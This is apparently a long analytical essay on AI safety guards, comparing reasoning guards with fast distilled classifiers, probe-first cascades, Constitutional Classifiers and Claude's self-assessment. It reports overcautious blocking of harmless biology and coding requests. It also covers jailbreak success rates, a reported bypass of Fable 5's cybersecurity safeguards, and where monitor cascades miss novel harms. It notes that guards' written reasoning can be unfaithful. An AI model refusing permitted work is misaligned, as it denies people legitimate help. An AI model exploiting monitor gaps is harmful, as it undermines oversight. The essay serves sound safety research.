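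OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, but gives no figures. Results on ToxicChat provide an example. Islam and colleagues list an F1 of 82.2 for a classifier built on the older T5 model and trained on ToxicChat's own labels, which is higher than gpt-oss-safeguard's score. The large LEG classifier, with only 304 million parameters, nearly matches gpt-oss-safeguard with 78.6 after training on the same dataset. However, the tests may have used different versions of the data.

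A likely reason is that labels contain information that the policy text leaves out. For ToxicChat, OpenAI gave its models a short handwritten policy. The people who labelled the dataset had to decide many borderline cases that no short policy mentions, and a classifier trained on thousands of their decisions can learn how they judged such cases. A company that has just adopted a new rule has no such decisions to train on. OpenAI therefore recommends reasoning from the policy when a harm is new or changing, or when examples are scarce, and suggests that a dedicated classifier may be worth training for more complex risks.

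### Policies that contradict the usual rules

*Safety Through Reasoning* tests guards on policies they weren't trained on. The DynaGuardrail tests (a different project from the DynaGuard guard) include bans on financial and tax advice. The CoSA tests use settings where normal safety rules don't apply, such as a game that allows slurs or a prosecutor's office that handles graphic descriptions of crimes. The table shows average F1 scores. All the guards except WildGuard are based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and all the trained ones used WildGuardMix as training data.

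| Guard | Standard benchmarks | DynaGuardrail | CoSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, which doesn't read the policy | 83.2 | 60.4 | 75.5 |
| Llama with no guard training | 77.4 | 74.6 | 82.2 |
| Trained on verdicts only | 83.2 | 87.1 | 81.8 |
| Trained on one sentence of reasoning | 84.1 | 87.6 | 83.7 |
| Trained on full reasoning | 84.1 | 87.6 | 88.2 |

WildGuard and the verdict-only Llama tied on standard benchmarks, but WildGuard did far worse on the custom policies. The verdict-only Llama, unlike WildGuard, apparently had the policy text in its input. That may not explain the whole gap, because the two guards also have different base models. On DynaGuardrail, the verdict-only Llama did almost as well as the guard that reasoned.

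Reasoning gives a large benefit only on CoSA, where it adds about 6 points. Llama trained on verdicts alone did no better on CoSA than Llama with no guard training, perhaps because it had practised applying the usual rules and never had to set one aside. But the CoSA tests seem to be small, since different guards often get the same score on a scenario. The reasoning guard's CoSA scores also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of about 2 points.

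The benefit nearly disappears with another base model, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, which averaged 83.1 over all the custom policies without reasoning and 83.4 with it. Reasoning raised its F1 on prompt injection (messages that try to override a model's instructions) from 82.6 to 91.6, but lowered it on the tax-advice ban from 87.4 to 74.5. The paper doesn't explain this drop.

Training on varied rules seems to help about as much as reasoning does. A Llama guard trained on 5,000 safety examples scored 86.2 on CoSA. Adding 1,080 conversations, each with its own instructions about which topics the chatbot may discuss, raised the score to 90.9. Both versions reasoned, so it is unclear whether a guard that gives only a verdict would gain as much from the extra conversations.

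### How many examples a new rule needs

A new rule comes with few examples, so a guard that needs few has an advantage. *Safety Through Reasoning* reports that reasoning guards can learn from small datasets. A guard trained on 5,000 examples with reasoning scored 84.2 on the standard benchmarks, about the same as one trained on the full dataset, and a guard trained on 500 still scored 82.8.

The figure for 500 examples depends on an unusually long training run, with 50 passes through the same examples. In a separate experiment, guards trained on four different random sets of 500 averaged only 74.6, probably because they made fewer passes through the data. The average rose to 78.0 with 1,000 examples, 82.8 with 2,500 and 84.0 with 5,000.

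The paper's tables don't establish its conclusion that reasoning guards need far fewer examples than verdict-only guards, because they include no verdict-only guard trained on 5,000 examples or fewer. Verdict-only training might also level off at 5,000. These experiments also measure how many examples a guard needs to learn a whole safety policy, and a guard that already knows the policy may need far fewer to learn one more rule. The small student in *HarmAug* learned to detect most encoded requests from 25 pairs mixed with ordinary examples.

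The researchers also trained one Llama guard to work in two modes. Half of its training examples included reasoning and half had only verdicts, and a marker at the start of each prompt indicated which kind of output to produce. Reasoning made almost no difference on standard benchmarks (84.7 without it, 84.6 with it) but raised the score on CoSA from 83.2 to 86.5. The researchers suggest using the verdict-only mode while the policy stays the same and the reasoning mode when it changes. In their tests, full reasoning took about 2.7 times as long as a verdict alone.

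### Having a rule in view and using it

A guard can have the policy in its input and still ignore it. *LPG* describes a test for this in which the only rule that a message breaks is deleted from the list. The message is now allowed, so a guard that applies the list should change its verdict to "safe".

DynaGuard, a guard built to follow user-written rules, did so in only 36% of cases when it ran without reasoning. In the other 64%, it flagged a message that no remaining rule prohibited. Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model, got 64% right without reasoning, and a version that reasons in writing got 82%. These scores may overstate how well the general-purpose models follow rules, because they flag fewer messages in the first place. If the score counts every allowed message as correct, a guard that called everything safe would get 100%.

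Another test reordered the rules without changing the policy's meaning. This lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%. The reasoning version of Qwen gave the same verdict across orderings for 89% of messages, compared with 80% for the version without reasoning.

DynaGuard's failures resemble those of a classifier given no policy. It has apparently learned that certain content is usually forbidden, and relies on that instead of checking the rules it is given. Written reasoning may help because it makes a model more likely to refer to particular rules, but a developer can also directly train a model not to ignore the rules in this way.

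### LPG's latent policy reasoning

LPG, a guard model with 4 billion parameters, receives the policy with every case and does most of its reasoning in latent steps. Four steps replace an analysis of what the user wants, and six replace an analysis of which rules apply. LPG then outputs a short verdict such as "unsafe, policy 3".

The model's training is designed to stop it from memorizing a policy. The researchers rewrote the categories of several public datasets as one-sentence rules and paired each example from those datasets with a newly drawn, shuffled list of 4 to 10 rules. Some lists also included rules from other datasets. Because the list keeps changing, the model can't rely on a rule's position or on one fixed idea of what is forbidden.

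The most important part of the loss compares LPG with a teacher that writes out its reasoning. It looks at the internal states of both models at the point where they begin the verdict:

loss = (1/L) × Σ SmoothL1(hₗ, tₗ) / σ(tₗ)

L is the number of layers, hₗ is the student's state at layer l, and tₗ is the teacher's. SmoothL1 measures the distance between the two states while limiting the effect of large differences. Dividing by σ(tₗ), the spread of the values in the teacher's state, puts all layers on the same scale. The student therefore learns to reach the state that written reasoning would have produced. Removing this term lowered accuracy on one benchmark by nearly 20 points.

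The main test averages 13.8 rules per example. The researchers shuffled the rules in half of the examples, and in 30% of the unsafe ones they deleted the rule that the message broke.

| Reasoning before the verdict | Accuracy | Time per message |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.1% | not given |
| Ten latent steps | 72.2% | 0.87 seconds |
| Written out | 73.1% | about 4.2 seconds |

The ten latent steps keep about four-fifths of the advantage of written reasoning. The guard with no steps used the same training data and still had the policy in its input, so this comparison nearly isolates the effect of the reasoning steps.

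LPG's headline accuracy of 84.5% is less informative because it averages this test with GuardSet-X, a benchmark on which LPG scored 96.9% after training on other examples from the same dataset. On a benchmark of policy violations by web agents, which LPG had not trained on, its F1 was 77.9, barely above the 77.0 of a small DynaGuard model and well below GPT-4o's 87.8.

The results from *LPG* and *Safety Through Reasoning* make it possible to compare the loss of the policy text with the loss of the written steps:

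| What the guard lacks | *LPG* (accuracy) | *Safety Through Reasoning* (average F1 on custom policies) |
|---|---|---|
| The policy text | 12 to 20 points lower | 68.8, against 84.5 with it |
| Written steps, with the policy kept | 68.1%, against 73.1% with them | 84.5, against 87.8 with them |

In both studies, removing the policy hurts performance several times as much as removing the reasoning steps. The comparisons are rough because the two rows of results come from different models. They also apply only to policies that the guard didn't learn in training. A classifier that has learned a policy well doesn't need the text until someone changes the policy.

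### What people need from an explanation

Suppose a guard flags the harmless question about removing one's own home address from people-search sites, and the person who asked it wants to appeal. They need to know which rule the guard applied and which part of the question seemed to break it. They can then reply that the address is their own, and a reviewer can settle the appeal by comparing the question with the rule, without knowing what went on inside the guard.

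An auditor checking whether a guard treats some groups of users more harshly does need to know what produced its verdicts, and so does a developer correcting the mistake. If the guard reacted to the words "home address", it needs more harmless training examples that contain them. If it wrongly treated the address as someone else's, it needs examples that differ in whose address it is. An explanation that sounds right but isn't the real reason could lead the developer to fix the wrong thing. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes how the model actually reached its answer.

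Fast guards can provide some of the information needed for an appeal. LPG outputs the rule it predicts a message breaks, but the paper measures accuracy only for the verdict, not for the rule.

The guards built by Islam and colleagues mark the words that make a message unsafe. After training on WildGuardMix, the large LEG classifier scored an F1 of 75.8 for finding these words in that dataset's test set. ARBITER, which writes out arguments for both sides, scored 78.1, and LR-GUARD, its latent student, scored 78.2. After training on ToxicChat instead, LEG scored 38.1 on the same test set, ARBITER 62.7 and LR-GUARD 62.2. LR-GUARD therefore kept ARBITER's ability to find these words, while LEG, a much smaller model, lost a lot of that ability on unfamiliar data. But the guards learned to mark words that annotators thought important, and these may not be the words that determined the verdict.

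### Explanations on request

A guard can also give its verdict first and explain it only when someone asks. *LatentGuard* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an early version of RealGuard, the latent guard that determines when to stop its own latent steps. When a reviewer wants an explanation, a separate 1-billion-parameter model receives the message and the guard's latent states and writes a short summary for each of the guard's three tasks. The summaries total about 120 tokens and take about a quarter of a second. LR-GUARD similarly rebuilds its teacher's reasoning on request, after the verdict.

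To train the summary writer, Liu, Li and colleagues had a language model pick out the essential sentences from GuardReasoner's training explanations. They then used the same model to judge the summaries. For the largest guard, it rated 87.7% of them acceptable, meaning that they were broadly consistent with the conversation and gave enough support for a judgement. People who checked 386 summaries agreed with the model about acceptability 95% of the time.

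This test measures whether a summary is useful to a reviewer, but not whether it is faithful. Another summary writer, trained with only the conversation as input, produced acceptable summaries 83.8% of the time. A model can therefore explain the guard's verdict almost as convincingly without any information about how the guard reached it. When the summary writer was given the latent states of the largest guard but not the conversation, only 59.0% of its summaries were acceptable.

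One of the published failures involves digoxin, a heart drug that can kill in overdose. A user asked whether it was fatal, and the chatbot answered that it was not. The guard labelled the answer harmless, and the summary writer explained that the answer gave factual information without negative implications. A reviewer who read only the summary would have had no reason to check the original exchange.

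Liu, Li and colleagues acknowledge that fluent explanations can support wrong decisions, and that an explanation can be useful for review without being faithful. They intend the summaries as aids for human reviewers. The summaries may be enough for an appeal, as long as the reviewer also reads the original message.

### Written reasoning can mislead too

Researchers have doubted for years that a reasoning guard's text is a reliable record of how it reached its verdict. If it were, distillation would be a serious loss to auditors. Islam and colleagues, citing 2023 work by Miles Turpin and others, say that a model's written reasoning need not reflect its actual decision process. The false premises that models wrote in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* are more recent evidence.

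Reasoning guards have similar problems, as the mismatches between ARBITER's written comparisons and its verdicts showed. OpenAI also warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can contain made-up content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model is supposed to apply. OpenAI chose not to train the reasoning text directly because it wants to see how the model reasons, but this means nothing in training corrects a misquoted rule. Someone handling an appeal should check any rule the guard cites against the real policy.

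The training data may make the problem worse. DeepSeek-R1 received the correct labels before it wrote the reasoning for *Safety Through Reasoning*, as GPT-4o did when it wrote GuardReasoner's examples. DeepSeek-R1 also had to avoid mentioning that it had been given the labels, and the researchers filtered out explanations that revealed this.

Reasoning written before a verdict still has an advantage over a summary written afterwards, because the guard processes it before answering. The reasoning can therefore affect the verdict, and a researcher can edit it to see whether the verdict changes. In Na's reasoning guard, however, new reasoning changed only about 5% of verdicts. For guards like that one, an auditor loses less when the reasoning disappears than one might expect from its length and detail.

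Auditors and developers can also learn what a verdict depends on by changing the input and running the guard again. If they delete the rule the guard cited and the verdict stays the same, that rule was probably not the reason, or at least not the only one. With a classifier that doesn't read the policy, they can change the message instead, for example by replacing "home address" with "the street where I live". Feng and colleagues found the refusal shortcut this way.

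Such tests take little time with a fast guard. The verdict-only guard in *Safety Through Reasoning* averaged 0.019 seconds per case, so it could judge about 50 altered versions of a message in a second. But someone first has to suspect what the guard is reacting to, and they may get that idea from reading a guard's reasoning, even when the reasoning is unreliable.

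## Can a deployed system keep deliberation in reserve?

An operator can use a cascade, in which a classifier that needs little compute screens every message and passes suspicious ones to a judge that needs more. If that judge reasons from the written policy, the service could respond quickly to ordinary messages and still deliberate about difficult ones, provided the first classifier can identify the difficult ones. OpenAI and Anthropic have both built cascades. OpenAI's judge reasons in writing, while Anthropic's is another trained classifier.

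### From written rules to training examples

Anthropic calls its guards Constitutional Classifiers. Each begins with a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what is allowed and what isn't. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example that Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly restricted class under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A language model uses the rules to write examples for training the classifier. For the home-address policy, the rules might forbid finding a private person's home and allow questions about removing one's own address from websites. The language model would then write many requests of both kinds.

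With this method, developers don't have to wait for users to supply examples. If the rule writers think of photos taken from someone's front step, the language model can write hundreds of requests about such photos, and training on them makes the photo request a familiar case for the classifier. The classifier may still fail on harms that neither the rules nor the generated examples cover.

Anthropic introduced the first version in 2025. It cut the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic also offered rewards for breaking the system, and participants found one universal jailbreak, a strategy that works on many questions. The classifiers increased computation by 23.7% and led Claude to refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless queries.

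The first version judged prompts and responses separately. But a response can look harmless without its prompt, as "Elm Street" does when the photo request is hidden. Anthropic therefore replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which reads each response together with its prompt. The new system was harder to break but cost 50% more to run.

### A probe in front of a larger classifier

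The version that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, published in January 2026 is much cheaper. Its purpose is to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe reads the activations of the Claude model that is answering the user, and after each token it estimates the probability that the exchange is harmful:

p = σ(W · ψₜ + b)

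This is the simple Gemini probe's formula, except that ψₜ holds the activations at token t instead of an average over the whole message. In their main experiments, Cunningham and colleagues used activations from every layer. Because the probe gives a running score, the system can stop a response partway through. The system averages the score over recent tokens so that a single odd token doesn't trigger it.

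A running score makes training harder, because each label covers a whole exchange. Suppose two conversations begin with the same chat about holiday photos, and only one goes on to ask which street they show. Ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% during the shared beginning, although nothing harmful has happened yet. Cunningham and colleagues solved this by giving each token a weight in the loss:

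wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σ exp(zₛ/τ)

Here zₜ is the smoothed score before squeezing, the sum runs over all tokens s in the exchange, and τ controls how unequal the weights are. Tokens with high scores get the most weight, so the probe can rate the harmless beginning of a harmful exchange as harmless with almost no penalty, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange is penalized heavily.

The probe in these experiments was distilled from the probabilities of a much larger classifier, which the researchers had fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4. Training on plain "harmful" and "harmless" labels worked about as well. Lee and colleagues similarly found that a student guard gained nothing from its teacher's exact probabilities.

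If the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller language models. The system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The larger classifier can thus reverse the probe's verdict. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −4, the final score is −0.7, which would let the exchange through if the system blocked only scores above zero. Averaging helps because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. On a set of about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, their scores agreed less than those of two ordinary classifiers, and the combination let fewer attacks through than either alone. Chegini and colleagues also got better results by combining direct and reasoned verdicts, but they had to produce the reasoned verdict, which takes more computation, for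 every case.

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, a trial in which a system's verdicts don't affect users. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal. The table compares four versions of the system.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious breaches per 100,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
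|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 1.87 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.89 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.88 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.51 | 0.050% |

The newest version costs about a fortieth as much to run as the exchange classifier. Newer models and software account for roughly a threefold saving, and screening with a probe accounts for the remaining saving of about fourteenfold. The probe almost eliminates the cost of the small classifier, which had to read everything in the earlier cascade and accounted for 77% of that cascade's cost.

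Anthropic reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from 0.38% for the original 2025 system to 0.05%. In the table, however, the older design's refusal rate is only 0.073%, and the earlier cascade's is slightly lower than the newest one's.

Red-teamers, people paid to try to break a system, spent about 1,736 hours and made 198,000 attempts on the newest version. They found one serious breach, defined as a method that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden test questions. Nobody found a method that worked on all eight. This is a good result, but one breach gives only a rough estimate of the rate. If the newest system had been as weak as the oldest in the table, that many attempts would have produced 3.7 breaches on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. If it had been only as strong as the earlier cascade, that chance would have been about 48%. Experts working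 outside the reward programme also found universal jailbreaks for the earlier cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

The larger model that this system keeps in reserve apparently doesn't deliberate. It is also a trained classifier, and Cunningham and colleagues don't describe it as writing any reasoning. Because it and the probe learned from similar synthetic examples, a kind of harm missing from those examples could get past both.

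### A reasoning model as the second judge

OpenAI's cascade keeps deliberation in reserve. For topics such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers pick out content on the topic, and Safety Reasoner then reviews it. OpenAI tunes the classifiers for high recall, which produces many false alarms.

Cunningham and colleagues point out that OpenAI's fast classifiers look for a topic, while their own probe looks for attempts to get harmful answers. A topic should be easier to recognise in a novel case, because a new way of misusing biology is still about biology. The photo request doesn't mention a home or an address, but it plainly asks where something is. A classifier that selects every question about locations would probably pass it to a reasoning guard, which could then work out from the policy that the answer would reveal someone's home.

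A topic filter also makes some policy changes easier. If the company bans helping anyone find a private person's workplace, the location filter may already select those requests, so only the policy text has to change. A rule about a different topic would need a new filter.

The drawback is the extra computation, since the reasoning model has to read every harmless question on the topic, including requests for directions and biology homework. OpenAI sometimes lets the user see an answer while Safety Reasoner is still reviewing it, and steps in afterwards if necessary. This works when a long conversation is gradually becoming dangerous, but not when the first answer contains a dangerous detail, such as a street name, because the user may have already read it.

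### What the second judge never sees

A cascade can catch a harmful message only if the first stage passes it on and the second stage then recognises it:

share caught = share passed on × share of those recognised

Suppose the first stage passes on 98% of familiar harmful cases and 60% of novel ones, and the second stage recognises 95% of whatever it receives. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Familiar cases | Novel cases |
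|---|---|---|
| Passed on by the first stage | 98% | 60% |
| Recognised by the second stage | 95% | 95% |
| Caught by the whole system | 93% | 57% |

Of every 100 novel cases, the system misses 43, and 40 of those never reach the second stage. A perfect second judge would therefore raise the share caught from 57% to only 60%. Improving the first stage from 60% to 80%, with the second judge unchanged, would raise it to 76%. The second judge's 95% rate is also optimistic if it learned from the same examples as the first. If it recognised only 70% of the novel cases it received, the system would catch 42%.

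The operator can lower the first stage's threshold so that it passes on more messages. If the first stage is a probe, nearly all the cost comes from the second judge, so sending it twice as many messages roughly doubles the bill. A lower threshold also helps only if novel cases score higher than most harmless messages. A classifier that reacts to the words "home address" may score the photo request lower than a cake recipe. And developers usually have to choose the threshold using cases they already know about. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, set the threshold in their earlier cascade so that the first stage flagged the vast majority of examples from internal red-teaming.

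Anthropic also had a first-stage failure when it searched for incidents in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents. Its selection method had missed another set of transcripts with internet access, and one of those contained a fourth incident, which careful reading of the 141,000 could not have revealed. Staff noticed the missing set only while gathering transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator.

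Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that had them, about 2% of the total. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. The first stage checked for signs that almost any such incident would leave, much as OpenAI's filters check for a topic, and Claude judged harm in the second stage.

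### Choosing when to deliberate

A service can find out what the first stage misses by sending a random sample of the messages it clears to the reasoning judge. Suppose again that a service gets 100 photo requests among 100,000 messages a month and its fast classifier clears all 100. If the judge checks a random 1% of cleared messages, the sample will include about one photo request a month. The chance that it includes none in six months is 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. But by then the service will have answered nearly 600 photo requests.

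Random checks are therefore better for finding a gap than for protecting people before it is fixed. Once reviewers notice a photo request, developers can write more examples and retrain the classifier. A clean sample is only modestly reassuring. If 300 random messages contain no violations, the true rate is probably below 1%, but 1% of 100,000 messages would still be 1,000 violations.

A service could also run two fast classifiers and escalate a message whenever either one flags it. If each flags 60% of novel cases and their mistakes are independent, at least one will flag 84%. If the second stage recognises 95% of the novel cases it receives, the system would catch about 80% of them overall, up from 57% with one classifier. If the two classifiers make exactly the same mistakes, the second adds nothing. The refusal shortcut that Feng and colleagues found affected several guards trained on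 similar data, so fully independent mistakes are unlikely.

Anthropic's probe and its larger classifier make relatively independent mistakes, which suggests that this approach could work. But in the cascade, the larger classifier runs only after the probe has flagged an exchange. The system therefore doesn't detect exchanges that the probe clears but the classifier would have flagged, and these are the disagreements that matter most for novel cases. Running both on a random sample of exchanges would reveal some of them.

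A model can also learn to decide when to reason. *EASE* (Shi, Wang and colleagues) trains small chat models, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, to do this. These models answer users, so they aren't guards, but they face the same choice. First, a larger reasoning model is shown the relevant safety policy and writes out its reasoning about harmful requests. The small model then learns to reproduce that reasoning without seeing the policy. After this stage, it reasons about nearly everything.

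To make the small model's reasoning more selective, Shi and colleagues tested the original version, which had learned only to refuse directly, on 10,000 disguised harmful requests. They took 1,500 that it had failed to refuse and paired them with written reasoning. They then trained the small model on these together with 1,000 plain harmful requests and 1,750 ordinary ones, all with direct responses. It learned to reason about requests that resemble the earlier failures and to respond directly to the rest. This training reduced the success rate of attacks by up to 17% compared with direct refusal training, and reduced the extra computation by up to 90% compared with reasoning about every request.

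A 1.5-billion-parameter student learned better from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model than from a far larger teacher, DeepSeek-R1. Shi and colleagues think the student couldn't follow DeepSeek-R1's more complex reasoning. They compared the teachers on only 250 prompts, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

Deciding whether to reason is a fast judgement, so it has the same weaknesses as other fast judgements. *EASE* teaches a model to deliberate about requests disguised in ways that fooled it before. The photo request isn't disguised and looks like an ordinary question, so the model would probably answer it without deliberating.

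### Claude's verdict on its own conversations

The money for a reasoning judge could instead go toward direct verdicts on all traffic. If a judge costs ten times as much when it reasons as when it gives a direct verdict, having it reason about 5.5% of traffic costs 55% as much as having it judge all traffic directly. Direct verdicts on everything might catch more novel cases, because no cheaper filter would decide which cases reach the judge.

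Anthropic has found a way to get such verdicts from a large model with little extra computation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses each of its own conversations. After Claude responds, the system adds a short instruction asking for a safety assessment. Claude states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and gives a one-sentence explanation. The system reuses the stored computation from the conversation, so it only has to process the instruction and generate a few tokens.

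On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a 1% false-positive rate. The stronger classifier was itself a prompted model, so these figures measure agreement with another model rather than with people who know the policy.

A 1% false-positive rate would be far too high for blocking. If one conversation in 1,000 breaks the rules, then among a million conversations, self-assessment would catch 780 of the 1,000 violations and wrongly flag about 10,000 harmless conversations, so only about 7% of its flags would be right. Anthropic instead uses the assessments to decide what to investigate. *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), describes a nightly process that groups the flags by organisation and sends accounts with repeated serious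 flags to the safety team. One person asking about one set of photos might be curious about a pretty street, but an account that asks about photos of 50 different women is much easier to judge.

Zhang and colleagues say that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse since June that other methods had not identified. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic found that a single customer had committed more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, and reported them to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September, self-assessment also helped find a group using Claude's coding tool to automate romance and investment scams.

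The training is a form of distillation. According to the same account, a more capable teacher model, Claude Mythos Preview, read the full safety rules and wrote example assessments, which Claude learned to imitate. Reinforcement learning then rewarded Claude for matching the teacher on points such as the type of harm and its urgency. Claude's short assessment leaves out the rule text and any long reasoning the teacher may have done, but Claude stays the same size and keeps its knowledge.

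Model size seems to matter a great deal. In a comparison of four models, the smallest caught about 16% of violations at a 1% false-positive rate, and the largest caught 96%. The researchers also removed all examples of either cyberattacks or financial fraud from the guard training. Claude's recall on the missing type of harm hardly fell, and for fraud it stayed at least 80%. This is direct evidence that a large model can quickly classify kinds of harm that its guard training left out.

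These kinds were fairly easy to leave out, though. Even the small LEG classifier recognised fraud without training on it, but it did badly on copyright. A similar test on copyright or the photo request would show more clearly what Claude loses without the rules in front of it.

In *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, O’Shei (2026) objects that self-assessment relies on the judgement of the same model that was misled. A separate guard may understand less, but it hasn't already been swayed by whatever persuaded Claude to answer. Anthropic's own test of self-assessment as a live filter suggests that it should not be the only defence. 凤凰网 reports that it reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because people who can see what gets blocked can keep trying until something works. O’Shei expects companies to combine self-assessment with separate controls that the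 model cannot override. A probe isn't fully independent either, since it reads the activations of the model it protects and has little to detect if Claude doesn't connect the photos with someone's home.

### The record of Claude Fable 5's classifiers

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, relies heavily on fast classifiers. When a classifier flags a request, the system usually passes it to a less capable Claude model. If the flag is a false alarm, this "fallback" is less disruptive to the user than a refusal, so Anthropic could tolerate more false alarms.

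Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* judged the filters almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes user reports that harmless requests set off the safeguards and that some sessions stopped in the middle of a task.

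According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company builds a "safety margin" into its cybersecurity classifiers by having them block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a request has to look clearly safe to get through. A wide margin is one way to handle novel cases, since the operator can block most unfamiliar requests when the classifier can't distinguish the dangerous ones. But the margin covers only requests that the classifier places near the boundary, and the classifier may place a novel case well inside the safe region.

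Researchers at Amazon soon found a way past the cybersecurity safeguards. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended access to the model. Anthropic says the technique allowed only routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. It nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and restored access on 1 July. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) noted that the new classifier also flagged harmless coding and debugging more often.

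The 99% score shows that developers can quickly teach a classifier about a weakness once someone has reported it. But that weakness was familiar by the time of the test, so the score is little evidence of how the classifier would handle the next one.

In August, Anthropic reduced the number of biology fallbacks by about 85%. The classifier doesn't read its policy when it screens a request, so changing the policy meant retraining it. Over several weeks, staff rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. Questions about symptoms and lab results now usually get through, while virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but it gives no figure for how many it misses. The 85%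 reduction therefore doesn't measure how much better the classifier has become at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

Some of the rules would be difficult for any guard to apply. In a separate account of the cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic lists four categories that the classifiers learn to distinguish: prohibited use, high-risk and low-risk uses that can serve attack or defence, and benign use. Whether many high-risk requests are legitimate or criminal depends on who is asking and whether they have permission. That information may not be in the conversation, and reasoning can't supply it. Anthropic is blocking these requests until it has better ways to verify users. The same problem arises when a lawyer needs a home address to deliver court papers.

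Another rule covers finding software flaws that other widely available models can't easily find. Which flaws it covers changes whenever a competitor releases a better model. A classifier trained in June would keep applying the boundary as it stood in June, and a reasoning guard would do better only if it had up-to-date information about other models.

Anthropic's announcements about Fable 5 omit much of the information needed to determine what its classifiers lost in training. They describe the classifiers as smaller AI systems but don't name the models they are built on or say how often they miss harmful requests. They also don't say whether the system uses the probe-first cascade from January, or whether the language model that wrote the training examples reasoned about the rules before choosing labels. On another page, Anthropic describes its classifiers in general as "prompted or specially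 fine-tuned Claude models", which leaves open whether any of the Fable 5 classifiers is given the policy with each message.

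## How far does the comparison with human habit hold?

If fast classifiers make mistakes for the same reasons as people acting out of habit, research on habit could help developers predict which cases a classifier will miss. The mistakes can look alike. People in the water-jar experiments kept using a method after it had stopped working, and a classifier that has learned to flag the words "home address" will also flag them in a harmless question. But similar mistakes can have different causes that need different remedies.

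### Point by point

| | Practised people | Fast classifiers | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they practise | Usually the slow method itself | Often only the verdicts | In part |
| Effect of uniform practice | No reason to check which method a problem needs | A surface feature is enough to predict the label | Yes |
| Cost of reversing a rule | Can exceed the cost of learning it | Low, because developers can start again from an untrained copy | No |
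| Does skill protect? | Often, while the rules stay the same | Larger guards tend to do better on other datasets | In part |
| Noticing a new case | Likely if it looks new | Only if the score happens to show it | Weakly |
| Returning to deliberation | Usually possible | Usually needs another model | No |

Logan's participants counted through the alphabet many times before they began to remember answers. A student model trained on verdicts alone never uses the slow method, so it is more like someone who has memorized an answer key. CoLaGuard, which first learned to write out its reasoning, is closer to the human case. A guard trained in two modes can also go back to reasoning, but most small classifiers have no slower method.

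Shiffrin and Schneider's participants were slow to adjust to the swapped letters because their old habit interfered. Developers can avoid this interference by discarding the trained classifier and training a fresh copy on corrected labels. The slow part is the human work of noticing the problem and preparing examples, which took Anthropic several weeks for Fable 5's biology classifier. A person, by contrast, can start following a new rule as soon as they hear it, even if clumsily.

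### Blocked abilities and missing ones

In the water-jar experiments, the control groups showed that practice had blocked an ability people normally have. When a small classifier allows the photo request, there is usually no control to compare it with, and the classifier may never have been able to connect a picture taken from a front step with someone's home.

A blocked ability may return after a few corrective examples, while a missing one may require a larger model or much more training. Fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) can hide an ability without destroying it. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), researchers fine-tuned models so that they could no longer model stories with a twist, but further training easily restored the ability. A guard built on a large language model might likewise keep knowledge that its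 verdicts no longer reflect.

### Fixation on earlier examples

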